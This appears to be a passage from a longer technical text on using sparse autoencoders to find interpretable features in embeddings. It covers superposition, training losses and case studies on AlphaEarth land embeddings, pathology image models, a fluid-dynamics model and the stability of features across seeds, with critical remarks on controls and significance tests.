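If an embedding's axes are arbitrary, its meaningful directions may combine several axes. Researchers now usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They call these directions features and label them instead of the raw dimensions. Features tend to be more specific than raw dimensions, but some of that specificity also appears when the list is random instead of learned.

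### More features than dimensions

The method rests on the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. According to this hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A 64-dimensional space can fit only 64 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. If most features are absent from most inputs, the overlaps rarely cause confusion.

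Suppose a two-dimensional embedding represents three features, with snow along (1, 0), orchards along (−0.5, 0.87) and airports along (−0.5, −0.87). A low value of the first dimension could mean an orchard or an airport, so no single label describes that dimension well. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because two axes can't line up with all three directions.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

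A sparse autoencoder turns an embedding e into a much longer list of activations z, one per feature, and rebuilds the embedding from them:

$$z = S(W_{\text{enc}}\,e + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The function S sets most activations to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. A common version uses ReLU for S and trains the network to minimise

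$$\lVert e-\hat e\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second applies the lasso's penalty to the activations, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them above zero. Training has to hold the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at a fixed length. Otherwise the network could halve every activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty without making the code sparser. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations, either k for each input or an average of k per input across a batch.

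Suppose the encoder in the invented example takes the dot product of the embedding with each feature's direction. A pure orchard gives −0.5 for snow, 1 for orchards and −0.5 for airports. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the decoder reconstructs the orchard's embedding exactly. A snowy orchard gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after ReLU the right features are active, but at half strength. The method therefore works best when few features occur together.

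*Position* (2025) explains that a sparse autoencoder can have more features than the embedding has dimensions, provided that each input uses only a few. Principal component analysis also summarises an embedding with a few numbers, but it uses the same components for every input. Rotating the embedding does not, in principle, change the sparse autoencoder's activations, because the encoder and decoder can rotate with it.

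### Sparse features of AlphaEarth

Benson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on AlphaEarth embeddings from 100,000 small patches of land around the world. Their main versions had 1,024 features, with about 16 active per pixel. As a control, they trained an encoder for 1,024 fixed random directions.

With 16 active features, the learned list left 2.7% of the embedding's variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the random list and 30% for the first 16 principal components. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, did no better than principal components because its 16 directions span the same subspace. The comparison with principal components favours sparse codes, since the choice of 16 features out of 1,024 can itself carry about 116 bits. The random list has the same advantage, so the drop from 22% to 2.7% better measures what training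 achieved.

The learned features looked much more specific than the raw dimensions: 88% of them distinguished at most one of the 20 land-cover and soil groups, compared with 12 for the median raw dimension. But the random list did equally well:

| | Learned list | Random list |
|---|---|---|
| Features that separate some class better than chance | 672 | 974 |
| Share of these aligned with at most one group | 88% | 89% |
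| Share aligned with no group | 80% | 76% |
| Median distance over which a feature's values stay similar | 20 to 33 km | 23 km |
| Map classes that some single feature recognises (60% threshold) | 140 | 129 |

Sparsity alone explains most of this. Suppose that a feature is active on a share p of a group's pixels and never elsewhere. A random pixel from the group then beats a random other pixel with probability p and ties with probability 1 − p. Counting a tie as half a win gives

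$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{p}{2}$$

A feature must be active on at least 30% of a group to reach the 65% threshold. Few features can do this for even one group, because the average feature is active on only 1.6% of all pixels.

The features were also worse detectors than the raw dimensions. For each group, Benson and colleagues picked the most specific aligned feature and the most specific aligned dimension. On average, the feature ranked a pixel in the group above one outside it 75% of the time, compared with 84% for the dimension. Someone who wants a single number that indicates cropland may be better off with a raw dimension, even though it also responds to other things.

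In other fields, sparse features have separated properties that principal components mix. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a principal component that combines clean and auxiliary detector activity, while the sparse autoencoder had separate features for the two. According to the paper, a supervised probe on all 256 dimensions should still predict a property better than any single feature.

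### Cell types in tissue images

*A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse features to compare 11 image models, eight trained on microscope images of tissue and three on ordinary photographs. The reference was a map of gene activity measured on the same tissue, so no one had to label the images.

For each model, the procedure was:

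1. Train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of 1.29 million image patches, with eight times as many features as dimensions and about 64 active per patch.
2. Cluster the features into 3,000 groups, so that every model has the same number of candidates.
3. Map 52 cell identities, such as plasma cells, across 112,056 patches from 27 tissue sections, using the activity of known marker genes.
4. For each identity, find the group that follows its map most closely and most specifically, and average the resulting scores.

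The score for group g and identity s is Q = ρ(g, s) − 3U, where ρ is the Pearson correlation and U measures how much g also correlates with other identities beyond what s explains. If g were s plus unrelated noise, its correlation with another identity s′ would be ρ(s, s′) × ρ(g, s). U is the root mean square of any excess over that value, with shortfalls counted as zero. An excess means g still has a positive partial correlation with s′ after controlling for s, as A57 might with leaf area after controlling for rainfall.

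Vilars and colleagues then repeated the scoring without the autoencoder. When they used all the raw dimensions, scores rose with embedding size, with a rank correlation of 0.88. They attribute this to larger embeddings having more candidates, and so more chances of a good match. The extra candidates are a real problem, but they may not be the main reason scores rose. The sparse scores use 3,000 groups for every model and still have a rank correlation of about 0.83 with embedding size, so the models with larger embeddings may be better.

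To equalise the number of candidates, every embedding was reduced to its first 768 principal components, and each component was split into its positive and negative parts. The published comparison is therefore between sparse features and principal components, not the original dimensions.

| | Sparse feature groups | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per model | 3,000 | 1,536 |
| Scores of the pathology models | 0.299 to 0.371 | 0.123 to 0.206 |
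| Scores of the photograph models | 0.214 to 0.232 | 0.054 to 0.092 |
| Gap between the two averages | 0.126 | 0.100 |
| Pairs of models that differ significantly, out of 55 | 32 | 31 |

The autoencoder added little to the ranking of the models. The rankings from sparse features and from components agreed well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.75 (the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders). Every pathology model beat every photograph model in both. The gap between the two groups was wider with sparse features, which Vilars and colleagues count in favour of those features, but all the scores were higher with them too. The pathology models scored 1.6 times as high as the photograph models with sparse features and 2.4 times as high with components.

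The sparse groups followed single cell identities more closely than the components did, with an average score over all 11 models of 0.315, compared with 0.14. The larger number of candidates can't explain the improvement, because the average was still 0.276 with only 1,000 groups. But Vilars and colleagues do not report a control with random directions, so some of the improvement could come from sparsity itself, as it did for AlphaEarth. Many cell types are confined to small areas, and a unit that is zero almost everywhere may match the map of such a cell type more easily than a component that varies across the whole section.

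### Screening 22,528 features in a fluid model

A long list of features also makes chance matches more likely. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) studied Walrus, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that predicts how fluids and similar systems change over time. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the 2,816 activations of a middle layer, which gave 22,528 features, with 32 active at a time.

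They looked for features related to enstrophy, the total squared rate of local rotation in a flow. In a simulation of fluid layers sliding past one another, they summed each feature's activation over the whole flow at each time step and computed Spearman's ρ with enstrophy. The best feature reached 0.85. To set a significance threshold, they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and took the 99th percentile of the resulting correlations, which was 0.30. About 10% of the features exceeded this threshold according to the text, but a figure caption gives 6%.

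Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that the best correlation is significant but that enstrophy does not single out a few features. However, their significance threshold is probably far too low, because it comes from shuffling, which destroys the order of the time steps. Enstrophy changes gradually, and a feature's total activation may too. Two gradual curves often correlate by chance. If both fall throughout the simulation, ρ is 1 whatever they measure. A shuffled curve jumps around at random, so it almost never correlates that strongly.

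A standard approximation shows how much this can matter. If the correlation between successive values is φ₁ in one series and φ₂ in the other, n time steps carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\varphi_1\varphi_2}{1+\varphi_1\varphi_2}$$

independent ones. For 100 steps and a φ of 0.95 in both series, this is about 5. By the usual test for a correlation, about 30% of unrelated features would then exceed 0.30, and about 3% would exceed 0.85. The value of 0.95 is invented, and features that switch on and off abruptly would have a lower one. But if the real value is anywhere near it, a best match of 0.85 among 22,528 features is unremarkable.

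The published thresholds are also hard to reconcile. A second screen, apparently for the rate at which enstrophy changes, had a threshold of 0.48. Shuffling puts the values of either quantity in random order, so the same procedure should give nearly the same threshold for both.

A better null would correlate the features from one simulation with the enstrophy of another. This would keep both curves smooth and preserve any trend common to all the simulations. Recording only the highest correlation across all features for each mismatched pair would also account for the number of features searched.

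The maps of feature activity give another reason for caution. Several features were active in similar places in two simulations at an early time step, but the similarity disappeared later. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald screened only sparse features, so we don't know whether some of the layer's raw dimensions would have matched enstrophy equally well.

### Different seeds, different features

Training the same autoencoder again can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in random seed. With about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders with the lasso penalty were more stable than those that keep the k largest activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the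 space, not a complete list of what the model uses.

Image models may give more stable features. Colin and colleagues trained two autoencoders for each of six models and found that between 50% (CLIP) and 84% (DINOv2) of the features had a match in the second autoencoder. They counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5, which is well above chance in embeddings with hundreds of dimensions. For AlphaEarth, the threshold should be higher, because the best match among 1,024 random directions in 64 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.4.

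Overall results can be stable even when individual features vary between runs. In the pathology benchmark, changing the seed hardly affected a model's average score. But one model's score for pancreatic islet cells ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 across five seeds, apparently because only some runs produced a feature for those cells. An analyst who used only one run could have concluded that the model does not represent islet cells.

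Stability across seeds can also expose features that only look meaningful. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained autoencoders on a normal GPT-2 and on one with random weights. Automatic explanations of the random model's features could still score well, but feature stability clearly distinguished the two models. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a change to the training method that makes features more stable. This would make labels easier to reproduce, though a stable feature could still be mislabeled.

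Even a perfectly stable method could not separate every feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, listing them separately does not improve reconstruction. For example, if every mangrove in the data stood in brackish water, one feature for both would reconstruct the embeddings as well as two.

### One concept, several features

The opposite problem is feature splitting, in which several features divide up one concept. Benson and colleagues found three AlphaEarth features that respond mainly to woody vegetation. Of the 2,000 patches that activated one of them most strongly, 80% had a tropical rainforest climate, while for another feature 91% had a subarctic or continental climate. Splitting could help an ecologist divide "forest" into types without labelled examples.

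As a stricter control than a shuffle, Benson and colleagues divided forest patches into random compact regions of the same size. These regions agreed with the climate and vegetation maps about as well as the features did, so the features may separate parts of the world more than types of forest. They also found that the leading features were close to the leading principal components cut into pieces that each cover one region. An autoencoder can thus turn a smooth gradient into several apparently distinct features, even if the model has no separate categories.

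The number of features in the list can affect how finely it divides a concept, and reconstruction error does little to help choose that number. Going from 512 to 2,048 features changed the explained share of AlphaEarth's variance by less than 0.01. An analyst could therefore label one "forest" feature or several, with no strong reason to prefer either list.

Comparing a dictionary of 1,024 sparse features with Rahman's 26 variables would also require 26,624 comparisons, up from 1,664 for the 64 raw dimensions. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a way to control the share of false discoveries when screening many features. For AlphaEarth, the analyst should run the same screen on a random list and on autoencoders trained with other seeds, and keep only labels that do better than the random list and recur across seeds.
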